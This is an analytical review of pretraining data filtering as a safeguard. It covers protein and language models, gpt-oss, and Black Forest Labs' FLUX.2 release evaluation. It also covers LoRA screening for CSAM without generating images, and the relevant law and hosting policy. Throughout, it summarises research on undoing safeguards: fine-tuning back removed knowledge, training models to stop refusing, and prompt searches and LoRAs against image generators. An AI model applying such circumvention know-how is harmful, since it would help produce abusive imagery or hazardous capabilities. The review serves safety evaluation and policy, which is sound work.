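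That much fine-tuning is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not very many, and expect that getting the data would be harder. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The strength of the safeguard may therefore depend mostly on how hard it is to find the removed material again.

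The closest thing to an independent replication uses medicine as a harmless stand-in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. A travel article with one paragraph about malaria, for example, would lose only that paragraph. They measured the effect as a slowdown,

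$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)},$$

where $C$ is the computing used to train the filtered model, $L$ is its error on medical text, and $C_0(L)$ is the computing with which an unfiltered model reaches the same error. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. Both figures grew with model size. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to guessing.

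Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as one that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge. The model trained with document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, needed only 1.5 times as much. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and comparison methods, so their results don't directly conflict, but they suggest that a tenfold advantage isn't a general rule.

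Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering was much less durable in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. They removed a sensitive class of proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models improved with size only 36 percent as much as unfiltered models on the sensitive proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance for less than 80 dollars, even in the largest model. Most of these sequences are public, so the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues relied on is largely absent.

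Rathi and Radford tested robustness only against fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues did not test inference-time methods either, but think some could require fewer resources than fine-tuning. A newer approach, *DETER* (2026), uses filtering as its main baseline and examines whether developers could instead use the excluded data to make a model harder to fine-tune on the subject.

### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

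OpenAI's results with gpt-oss look like a counterexample. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the company filtered hazardous material from the training data with filters built for GPT-4o and cut several datasets related to the hazardous subject by about half. To test the effect, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that does about as well on general benchmarks but was trained without the same cuts. The team trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on the hazardous subject, but the two performed similarly.

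One likely reason is that halving a dataset removes few facts entirely. If 100 documents describe the same technique, about 50 remain, and a large model may need far fewer to learn it. Wallace and colleagues interpret the result more hopefully, suggesting that further training on related text might not quickly make gpt-oss much more capable. But they also list restoring the filtered documents as an untested way to make the model more capable.

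The comparison is also much less controlled than O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models whose training may have differed in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether the filters from GPT-4o had also screened o4-mini's training data. If so, the comparison tested only the halving.

They also do not say how many documents the filters removed or what share of the hazardous material the filters caught. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit such details, and conclude that how well filtering works may depend on how a developer does it. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, need stricter filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as their models grew, which suggests otherwise, but gpt-oss-120b is more than 60 times as large as their biggest model. The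 gpt-oss result is therefore good evidence that a mild reduction in hazardous material achieves little, but weak evidence against thorough filtering.

### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has been less successful against propensities, which are behavioral tendencies such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which removing toxic or otherwise harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate through prompts, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models from one of these studies and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

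They suggest the difference lies in how much exact information the behavior requires. The floor plan of a particular church appears in only a few documents, and a model trained on none of them can't work it out from other text. Writing an insult takes only ordinary words and some idea of what hurts people, which a model can learn from novels, news reports and arguments about politeness. A filter that removed all such text would not leave a useful model.

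The earlier studies also proposed that a model has to see some toxic text to recognize and avoid it. To test whether filtering out knowledge causes the same difficulty, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They explain that token removal succeeds because the model only has to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. Toxic text can't be recognized this way, because its individual words are familiar from harmless contexts.

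Casper and colleagues similarly judge that filtering works for entire fields of science or engineering but not for simple propensities or very narrow scientific topics. A model can presumably piece together a narrow topic from related material that the filter allows. They leave open whether filtering can help with cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Information supplied at the time of use

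A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breakers made models worse at using the abstracts, but Casper and colleagues point out that this protection doesn't withstand tampering. They know of no tamper-resistant safeguard against supplied information.

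Web search makes this a practical concern. When Wallace and colleagues tested how capable gpt-oss could become in the hazardous subject, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. That is true when the document gives a single clear answer, but a model might also help someone choose between sources and combine them. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suggest that models that know a field may also search it better than models that don't. As far as they know, nobody has directly tested this with large models on complex tasks.

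This weakness can be useful for a hosted model, because the provider can keep sensitive documents in a separate database that only trusted users can access.

Image generators have a similar weakness. Even a model that never learned a concept can sometimes reproduce a picture of it from noise obtained by inverting that picture.

### Images that combine lawful elements

An image generator can combine things that appeared only separately in its training data. For example, a model trained on pictures of churches and pictures of airplanes can draw an airplane parked inside a church. Removing known CSAM from a dataset is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a model trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to combine the two. Child-safety organizations recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta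 and Google have pledged to follow these organizations' recommendations.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering would work if a developer removed pictures of children from the training data. Of the more than 20 automatic detection methods it compared, the best found 94 percent of these pictures but also flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children. Missing 6 percent would still leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of several billion pictures.

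The team then trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, one with 2.3 million pictures and one with 34 million. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless, legal substitute for the unlawful combination, and had people judge the results. The filter clearly made such pictures less common. But with ordinary prompts, more than a fifth of the filtered models' pictures still showed a child wearing glasses. A 95 percent chance of getting at least one took 12 attempts with the smaller dataset's model and 9 with the larger one's. An automated search over prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7.

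These models had therefore learned the concept from the pictures that the filter missed. The search varied the prompts and kept any starting noise that worked. It did not optimize the noise or the embeddings, so the results don't show how much further optimizing them would get.

To find out what a perfect filter would achieve, the team used a cartoon character that first appeared after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Neither the character's name nor 20 descriptions of it produced a recognizable picture. After fine-tuning on pictures of the character, the model could draw it easily. Fine-tuning also removed nearly all the protection from the models trained on filtered data. This fits the results for language models, where missing knowledge is hard to draw out with a prompt but can be put back. However, the test used only a few prompts and no optimization.

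Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none. That conclusion is fair when users are willing to fine-tune the model. A better detector could still make a difference against people who only write prompts, but the team used a simpler substitute for the real material, so their results can't show how much.

Filtering also changed how the model drew things related to the removed content. After training on the filtered version of the larger dataset, which contained only pictures with faces, the model was worse at drawing playgrounds, and its pictures of women more often looked like paintings. A standard measure of overall image quality mostly showed no significant change. A developer that filters image data, as Black Forest Labs does, could therefore easily miss such effects unless it tested related concepts individually.

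## The FLUX.2 release decision

Black Forest Labs, the German and American company behind the FLUX image generators, filtered its training data for FLUX.2 and used other safeguards as well. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the whole process, from choosing the data to asking websites to take down misused copies.

FLUX.2 includes five open-weight models. Black Forest Labs released the largest, the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [dev], on November 25, 2025, according to the models' code repository, *FLUX.2*. Four smaller [klein] models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, followed on January 15, 2026. The company published its safety account on February 24, after all five were public.

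### Filtering and fine-tuning

The company first removed several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from the training data. It also removed known CSAM, with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that works to prevent online abuse. It aimed to leave the model with less harmful material to reproduce or to combine with lawful pictures into unlawful ones.

Outsiders can't check how much the filter missed. The company gives no detection rate, and the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* page reports finding no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev].

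The company then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, for both text prompts and images uploaded for editing. It doesn't explain the training method, so readers can't tell how closely it resembles published erasure methods such as ESD. Most of this process predates FLUX.2. NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev*, a page about an earlier FLUX model, describes the same partnership, followed by rounds of fine-tuning and outside evaluations.

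### Cinder's test

An outside firm, Cinder, tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). FLUX.2's developer used the results to plan further fine-tuning and then to decide on release. It also had Cinder run the same test on rival open-weight models, including some that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had developed or funded.

The test used about 3,800 prompts, some with one or more pictures. Some prompts were open requests for NCII or CSAM, while others were disguised or meant to assemble the image from harmless parts. Human labelers judged the outputs, which avoids the detector errors that complicate many erasure studies. They also noted how a model avoided a violation, for example by ignoring the prompt or cropping the picture.

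Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many "vulnerabilities" as other popular open-weight models. Fine-tuning had reduced violations by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints. The smallest models had the fewest.

These figures also suggest that filtering alone was not enough. The earlier checkpoints produced between 4 and 50 times as many violations as the finished models, even though the order of the steps implies that they had already been trained on the filtered data.

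A controlled experiment supports this reading. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same small image generator on sets of pictures with different numbers of unsafe images. They gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them adversarial, and used a classifier to judge the results. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs.

| Training pictures | Unsafe outputs (%) |
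|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4 |
| 1.2% unsafe, the original mix | 20.6 |
| None that one classifier flagged | 16.6 |
| None that any of four classifiers flagged | 13.6 |
| Real photographs, none that one classifier flagged | 23.1 |

The team trained most of the models on AI-generated pictures, and the last row shows that switching to real ones made the remaining problem worse. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. It reduced unsafe pictures only when someone was trying to get them, since every model produced them about 1 percent of the time with ordinary prompts. Nudity and sexual content, the main targets of the FLUX.2 filter, responded most clearly to the share of unsafe training pictures. The team did not test CSAM or NCII, and could not have done so legally.

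### What the relative rates leave out

If an early checkpoint produced 100 violations, a reduction of 77 percent would leave 23 and a reduction of 98 percent would leave 2. How often the finished model fails also depends on how many attempts Cinder made. The rate would have fallen from 50 percent to 11.5 or 1 percent with 200 attempts, and from 1 percent to 0.23 or 0.02 percent with 10,000.

The comparison with rivals has the same gap. The company's chart shows each model's violation rate relative to that of the worst model tested, Hunyuan Image 3.0. If model $i$ produced $v_i$ violations in $n_i$ attempts, and the worst model produced $v_w$ in $n_w$, the chart shows

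$$r_i = \frac{v_i/n_i}{v_w/n_w}.$$

A reader who knows only $r_i$ can't recover $v_i/n_i$. Suppose a FLUX model fails a tenth as often as the worst model. If the worst model fails in 60 percent of attempts, the FLUX model fails in 6 percent, and someone who makes a dozen independent attempts has about an even chance of at least one violation. If the worst model fails in 5 percent of attempts, the FLUX model fails in 0.5 percent, and the chance of at least one violation in a dozen attempts is about 6 percent.

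The number of attempts on each model is also unclear. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model card for the largest model, reports about 2,800 prompts in its final test, including the comparison with rivals. The larger total may therefore include later tests of the [klein] models. Small violation counts would make the ratio uncertain. If a rival had 100 violations and a FLUX model had 10 in the same number of attempts, the 95 percent range for the ratio would be about 5 to 19.

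The models also weren't all tested on the same things. The test included text prompts and image edits, and models that handle only one of these were tested only on that one. If every model failed on 2 percent of text prompts and 10 percent of image edits, a model that does both would fail 6 percent of an evenly divided test. It would look three times as bad as a text-only model, although the two are equally safe on text. This could have made FLUX.2 look worse or better than it should, and separate failure rates for text prompts and image edits would show which.

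Black Forest Labs commissioned the test and chose which results to publish. The results could still be right, and small flaws in the comparison could not easily explain a tenfold difference. But the company must know the absolute rates, and publishing them would have made its case much easier to assess.

### Marginal risk as a reason to release

The company had Cinder test rival models to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. One can put the idea in a simple form. Let $u_i$ be how useful existing model $i$ is to someone who wants to misuse it, and suppose that this person picks the most useful one. A new model then adds

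$$\Delta = \max(u_1,\dots,u_n,u_{\text{new}}) - \max(u_1,\dots,u_n).$$

If the new model is less useful for misuse than one already available, $\Delta$ is zero, and withholding the new model would not stop this person. Releasing it could reduce harm if people who would have used a less protected model switch to it.

The argument is reasonable, but a violation rate measures only part of $u$, which also depends on realism and the ability to edit pictures of real people. Black Forest Labs describes FLUX.2 as among the most capable open-weight families, so it could be more useful for misuse when it fails, even if it fails less often than other models. Someone willing to fine-tune a model would care less about its original failure rate than about what it can do after fine-tuning, which Cinder did not test.

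The baseline is also weak, because if each developer only has to do better than the least safe models already available, one careless release makes the next easier to justify. Neither the company's account nor the [dev] model card states a violation rate that would have stopped the release. Adding an absolute limit to the comparison would address this problem.

The company has other reasons to publish weights. Black Forest Labs' launch announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025), argues that researchers, artists and developers everywhere should shape the technology, and describes a business that pairs open-weight models with paid services. In Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), its chief executive, Robin Rombach, asks governments and companies to make open and responsible development the norm. These arguments concern the benefits of release and still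 apply if $\Delta$ is somewhat above zero, so a full case for release would weigh those benefits against $\Delta$.

### Licences, filters and takedown requests

Black Forest Labs released [dev] and the two larger [klein] models under a non-commercial licence. The *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users to either run content filters or have outputs reviewed before passing them on. It bans generating CSAM or NCII and circumventing the model's protections. The same terms cover modified versions, and any breach ends the licence automatically. The company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require paying customers to use filters or review. The non-commercial licence allows research in general, but read literally, its ban on circumvention has no exception for researchers who test the safeguards.

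The two smallest models have a much looser licence, Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. For these, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* only encourages filters. The model card lists prohibited uses but adds that nothing in the card changes the licence. The company expects its lightest models to be the most widely used on people's own computers, so the models likely to spread furthest have the fewest conditions. The company could defend this choice by pointing out that the [klein] models also did best in Cinder's test. Even so, the choice relies more on the safeguards inside the model, and the card advertises the 4B Base model as ideal for fine-tuning.

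Black Forest Labs includes prompt and output filters with the weights. It reports that further tests with Cinder suggested standard moderation could nearly eliminate the remaining violations. This evidence is useful for a company running FLUX.2 as a service, but not for private copies.

After release, the company looks for misuse, sends takedown requests to websites and businesses, and may ban offenders from its hosted service. It also says it may contact known deployers of [dev] at random to check that they use filters or manual review. These measures can reach a public website but not someone who generates pictures at home and shares them privately.

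### Searches and modifications that the test left out

The company describes only attempts that a user could type or upload, and no optimization of the starting noise, latents or embeddings. The test therefore supports claims about resistance to prompts, including deceptive ones, but not about resistance to optimization of the model's other inputs. Resistance to the two can differ greatly, as Receler's results with learned embeddings in *M-ErasureBench* showed, although those results came from an older generator and FLUX.2 may do better or worse.

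The company also doesn't say how many seeds Cinder tried for each prompt. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts with 16 seeds each on the model they trained on filtered images. About 57 percent of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 2 percent always did, and 40 percent did so with only some seeds. A tester who generated one image per prompt would have missed many of the prompts in that last group.

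Black Forest Labs acknowledges, without explaining why, that it "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning or adding LoRAs (small files that change how a model behaves). The law restricts training a model on the material in question, but a developer can use a lawful substitute, as Creţu and colleagues did with pictures of children wearing glasses. An evaluator could also use harmless concepts to test whether the company's fine-tuning method survives optimized noise or embeddings.

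The company replies that its mitigations should still make misuse harder, because an attacker would need more expertise, data and computing power to undo them. It expects moderation on sites that host LoRAs to limit the spread of modified versions. The mitigations are likely to make misuse somewhat harder, but fine-tuning undid nearly all the benefit of filtering in Creţu and colleagues' image generators, and the company's prediction has not been tested with measurements on FLUX.2.

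Harmless fine-tuning is also worth testing, given how the company promotes the base models. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four classifiers had all judged safe. The model's rate of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, possibly because it became more capable and realistic overall. FLUX.2 received safety fine-tuning that their model did not, so the effect on FLUX.2 could be smaller. It could also be larger if ordinary fine-tuning weakens that safety training too, as it weakens refusals in language models.

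### Outside evidence on FLUX.2 and its rivals

There is little independent evidence, and most of it concerns other harms. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, tested FLUX.2 [dev] without filters on a much broader range of harmful edits and found no consistent advantage over two other open-weight models. This doesn't contradict Cinder's results, because a developer can suppress sexual abuse imagery and leave other harmful content largely alone. Friedrich and colleagues likewise note that a release can be safe under a policy aimed at CSAM and NCII but unsafe under a broader one. "Ten times fewer vulnerabilities" should therefore not be taken as a claim about the model's general safety.

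Other evidence is less direct. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested the older FLUX.1 [dev], which produced unsafe images for 62 percent of hate-speech prompts, compared with 70 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Alice, a second testing firm, describes its work on FLUX in *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026). That work covers NCII and child safety, but Alice is a supplier writing about its own customer, not an independent evaluator.

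Cinder's comparison also doesn't show what safeguards the rival developers used or what tests they ran before release. Indirect evidence about the field as a whole comes from Friedrich and colleagues, who studied 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. They found that the share of unsafe outputs rose by about six percentage points a year, while nudity stayed roughly flat. They think developers may be filtering sexual content and paying less attention to other categories, although more capable models could also score worse simply because their pictures are more realistic. They call for more openness about safeguards and cite Black Forest Labs and OpenAI as examples.

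FLUX.2 is no longer the company's latest family. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open-weight successor on October 15, with 5.6 billion parameters, a new licence and a version intended for fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) followed on December 3 and offers companies licensed weights to adapt on their own data. The February results cover neither model. The company also trained FLUX 3 on video and audio, so it would have to repeat the tests to know whether the same safeguards still work.

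## Law, hosting platforms and the choice to release

Takedown requests like those of Black Forest Labs have limited effect. The law and the sites that host modified copies largely determine what happens after a release, so both are relevant to deciding whether to publish the weights.

### Evidence of harm

Modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM, as Bengio and colleagues also report, and adding a LoRA is a common modification. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 35,000 modified versions on public hosting sites that could make non-consensual images of particular people. It also cites a study of one online forum where 55.8 percent of targets weren't celebrities, up from 4.7 percent in earlier research. This evidence mostly concerns fine-tuned models and doesn't show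 how much abuse, if any, comes from optimizing the inputs of an unmodified model.

The most quoted figures come from NCMEC, the American reporting center, which received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. A WebWire press release about MIT research, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, gives more than 1.5 million for 2025 and describes them all as reports of AI-generated CSAM. That description may be too narrow, since Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that the 67,000 also included other kinds of child exploitation involving generative AI, such as grooming guides.

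Also, the center counts reports rather than images or offenders. US law requires platforms to report CSAM when they become aware of it, so the total depends on how hard companies look, and one large company could raise it sharply by starting to scan. Reports grew about 22-fold in a year, but the number of images people made with AI may have grown much more or much less.

Other counts have also risen. The Internet Watch Foundation found 26,362 percent more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024. That is about 265 videos for every one the year before, so the 2024 number must have been small. Surveys don't depend on what companies report. In one by the child-safety organization Thorn, cited in *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), 1 in 17 American teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nude images.

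The history of Stable Diffusion suggests that developers' choices affect how people use a model. Stability AI trained versions 1.x on loosely filtered web images, filtered adult content out of the data for version 2, and appears to have included it again for the later SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivatives tagged as sexual on Civitai, a popular site for sharing modified models. They found 37,075 for versions 1.x, 186 for version 2 and 19,015 for SDXL.

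The team sees a strong association with filtering but allows that other factors may have contributed. Judging by the team's own ratios, one was that version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. Versions 1.x had 0.49 sexual derivatives for every other derivative and version 2 had 0.20, which implies about 76,000 non-sexual derivatives of versions 1.x and only 930 of version 2. The lower ratio therefore explains a factor of only about 2.5 in the 200-fold difference in sexual derivatives. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because of the filtering, so its unpopularity may itself be partly an effect of filtering. If so, filtering reduced misuse of that model partly by sending people to others, and a developer can't count all of the difference as harm prevented.

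Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent abuse by itself. It lets the host withdraw a harmful feature, but the host has to choose to do so. In late December 2025, people began using xAI's hosted chatbot Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and it produced up to 7,751 sexualized images in an hour. The social network X, where Grok posted the pictures, then limited the feature to paying subscribers. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that journalists could still use it for free on Grok's website and app.

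### Testing without making an image

Nearly all the probes for erased concepts end with someone checking a generated image. That is harmless when the concept is a church, but generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, even for an evaluation. Kale and colleagues describe what US law allows each group to do. Developers can use digital fingerprints of known CSAM but, with narrow exceptions, can't hold the images or train on them. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold and train on the images but can't generate new ones. Only law enforcement can do all of this, and it may lack the money or expertise to test models. Developers therefore either test harmless substitutes or skip the test.

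Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, found a way to examine LoRAs without producing a picture. The team, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, attaches a LoRA to its base model and feeds in random noise with no prompt. The program records the network's internal states as it processes the noise, and averages them over $T$ sampling steps and $m$ blocks of noise:

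$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the LoRA, $\nu_j$ is one block of noise, and $H^{(t)}$ is the internal state at step $t$. The result, $\Phi(\Delta)$, is a list of numbers that serves as a signature of how the LoRA changes the model. The program never decodes a latent into an image. A simple classifier learns from the signatures of LoRAs whose purpose is known and then labels new LoRAs. If the method works, LoRAs trained on churches should have similar signatures whoever made them, and those signatures should differ from those of LoRAs trained on airplanes.

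The team trained 1,000 LoRAs on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the datasets and training settings. They compared their method with a simpler one that classified the LoRAs' raw weights. The simpler method sometimes did better, partly because it recognized particular datasets. The team then took LoRAs from Civitai and removed one superficial clue. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the simpler method's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the new method's rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

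In the main test, authorized organizations held the 126 LoRAs specialized for CSAM, and the researchers never possessed them. Of these, 18 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1 [dev]. The test also included about 1,000 LoRAs from Civitai, some harmless and some made for adult content. The method identified all 126 CSAM LoRAs.

The 100 percent that WebWire reports as accuracy is the detection rate, which leaves out false alarms. For FLUX, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of the harmless LoRAs. It also flagged 1.9 percent of the adult ones, though the team suspects that some of those may have been trained on CSAM. For the other two models, it flagged fewer than 1 percent of the harmless LoRAs.

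The samples are also small. By the same calculation as for seed tests, a detector that caught 18 out of 18 could still miss up to 15 percent of such LoRAs, at 95 percent confidence. The limit is about 8 percent for 34 out of 34 and 4 percent for 74 out of 74. The team presents the results as evidence that the groups can be told apart in the current data, and cautions against expecting near-perfect detection on a real platform.

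False alarms would matter a great deal on a large hosting site. Suppose one FLUX LoRA in 1,000 is specialized for CSAM. Among 100,000 uploads, the classifier would correctly flag about 100 and wrongly flag about 4,200, so only about 2 percent of its flags would be correct. A site could still use it to decide which uploads to hold back for review. Reviewers would have to rely on descriptions, the uploader's history and other context, because generating a test picture would be illegal.

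The experiments tested only whether someone had trained a LoRA directly on CSAM. The press release on WebWire quotes Suriyakumar making a broader claim, that platforms and police can now test whether a model "is capable of generating CSAM". The paper doesn't cover combinations of LoRAs or merged models, and it leaves base models for later research. The method can't help when someone steers an unmodified model with optimized noise or embeddings, because there is no LoRA to inspect.

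A developer testing whether a safeguard against CSAM survives a search still has to use harmless substitutes. Mai and colleagues warn that researchers don't yet know which substitutes support valid conclusions about the real material, because a model may represent the two differently. They suggest that authorized organizations repeat the tests on real material once the law allows it.

### What the law covers

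Mai and colleagues compare the law of England and Wales with that of the United States. The table summarizes how each treats AI-generated images.

| | England and Wales | US federal law | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making CSAM | Illegal | Illegal if obscene or if it shows an identifiable child | Illegal in most states |
| Making intimate images of an adult without consent | Illegal | Not covered | Varies |
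| Sharing such images | Illegal | Illegal | Varies |
| Making tools intended for CSAM or NCII | Illegal under a 2026 Act | Not covered | Illegal in a few states |
| Authorized testing | Enacted but not yet operating | No exemption | No exemption |

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photorealistic AI-generated indecent images of children under the term "pseudo-photograph", and a 2009 Act covers cartoons and other non-photorealistic images. Parliament addressed the making of non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of adults in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence to create, possess or distribute a program intended for making child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It also covers tools for making NCII.

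The offence for CSAM generators depends on what someone made the program for, and the ability to produce CSAM is not enough. A general-purpose generator therefore doesn't become illegal just because a search over its inputs can recover an erased concept. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions in either jurisdiction, so it is unclear what evidence of intent a court would accept when investigators find a model without any prompts or images.

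Section 111 of the same 2026 Act creates a "technology testing defence", which lets the government authorize organizations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM or NCII. This would remove the main legal obstacle to direct testing, but the government is still implementing it.

The US Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that the constitutional protection of speech covers wholly synthetic imagery unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which prohibits obscene synthetic depictions. Whether a picture is obscene depends partly on community standards and on whether it has serious artistic or scientific value. An evaluator can't determine that before generating the picture, or even by looking at it afterward, and no exemption protects an evaluator who guesses wrong.

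For images of adults, the main federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to share intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act doesn't cover making or possessing the images, so it doesn't affect someone who generates them on a private computer and keeps them there.

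Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws from 44 states and found only five that explicitly address technology companies or their tools. States also differ on what makes a tool unlawful. In Tennessee the test is what the tool was designed to do, and under a Texas law it is whether producing CSAM was the developer's sole intent. Minnesota passed a law in May 2026 based on what a service does. It bars websites, apps and other software from letting users undress an identifiable person in a picture, but exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill of the user. Ding and colleagues read the Minnesota law as covering apps but not the underlying models.

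Arkansas comes closest to imposing a duty on open-weight developers. Its attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer did not have "reasonable safeguards." Suppose a developer has erased a concept from its model, and the erasure withstands ordinary prompts but fails against optimized embeddings. A court might find that safeguard reasonable because few users would optimize embeddings, or unreasonable because published tests had shown the weakness.

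Another unsettled question is whether a model's weights could count as illegal images. Guidance in both countries treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. That rule is easy to apply to a zip file, which stores an exact copy, but harder to apply to a model, which stores patterns learned from many pictures. Mai and colleagues cite a study that recovered only 109 near copies from 350,000 of the most-duplicated training images, so exact storage seems rare. A court would also have to ask how an expert recovered a picture, since inversion can make even an untrained model reproduce a picture the tester supplied.

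In the European Union, member states define the crimes and EU directives set minimum standards. Directive 2011/93 requires states to punish the production of CSAM, including realistic images of children who don't exist, though states may exempt some of these images when the person who made them keeps them for private use. Directive 2024/1385 gives states until June 2027 to criminalize making and then publishing manipulated sexual images of someone without their consent, where serious harm is likely. It doesn't require states to punish people who make such images but don't publish them.

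The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, but they must still publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, whose developers must also carry out adversarial testing. The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so these rules may have changed.

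Some measures that child-safety researchers want are still only proposals in the United States. Kale and colleagues ask for a legal route for vetted institutions to test models, liability for people who intentionally build or distribute models for CSAM, and mandatory child-safety assessments before deployment. They also want developers to disclose whether they filtered CSAM from their training data. England and Wales has now legislated on testing and liability.

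### What hosting platforms can do

Most people who use a modified model get it from one of a few hosting sites, so the sites' rules have a large effect. In spring 2025, Civitai banned models that imitate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, another hosting site. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but some of the models remained there for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. A ban on one site evidently achieves much less if other sites enforce their rules slowly.

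Hosting sites mostly act after someone complains. Some also keep lists of known harmful files, but Kale and colleagues point out that these lists miss files with even minor changes. Model descriptions are unreliable too. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 200 image generators from Hugging Face with three existing methods of adversarial prompting. Many models kept some of their safeguards, while others looked harmless until systematic testing showed they were unsafe. The team also found that relying on a detector alone substantially overstates the risk, because some flagged pictures were garbled or no longer matched the request.

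Screening each LoRA on upload, with a method like Suriyakumar and colleagues', would let a hosting site act before anyone downloads it. The team warns that such screening could become censorship without clear policies and human oversight. People who make harmful models will look for ways around the screening, so the team asks researchers who find weaknesses to report them privately and publish only after current users have a fix.

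Determined people can find the same files elsewhere when a platform removes them, but Kamachee and colleagues argue that making something harder to find still reduces its use. They cite research on piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, and note that many people who make NCII are minors with little technical skill. The comparison with piracy is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while no lawful product replaces abusive images. The point about skill is persuasive, since a teenager who can't find a ready-made tool is unlikely to build one or to run a search over a model's embeddings.

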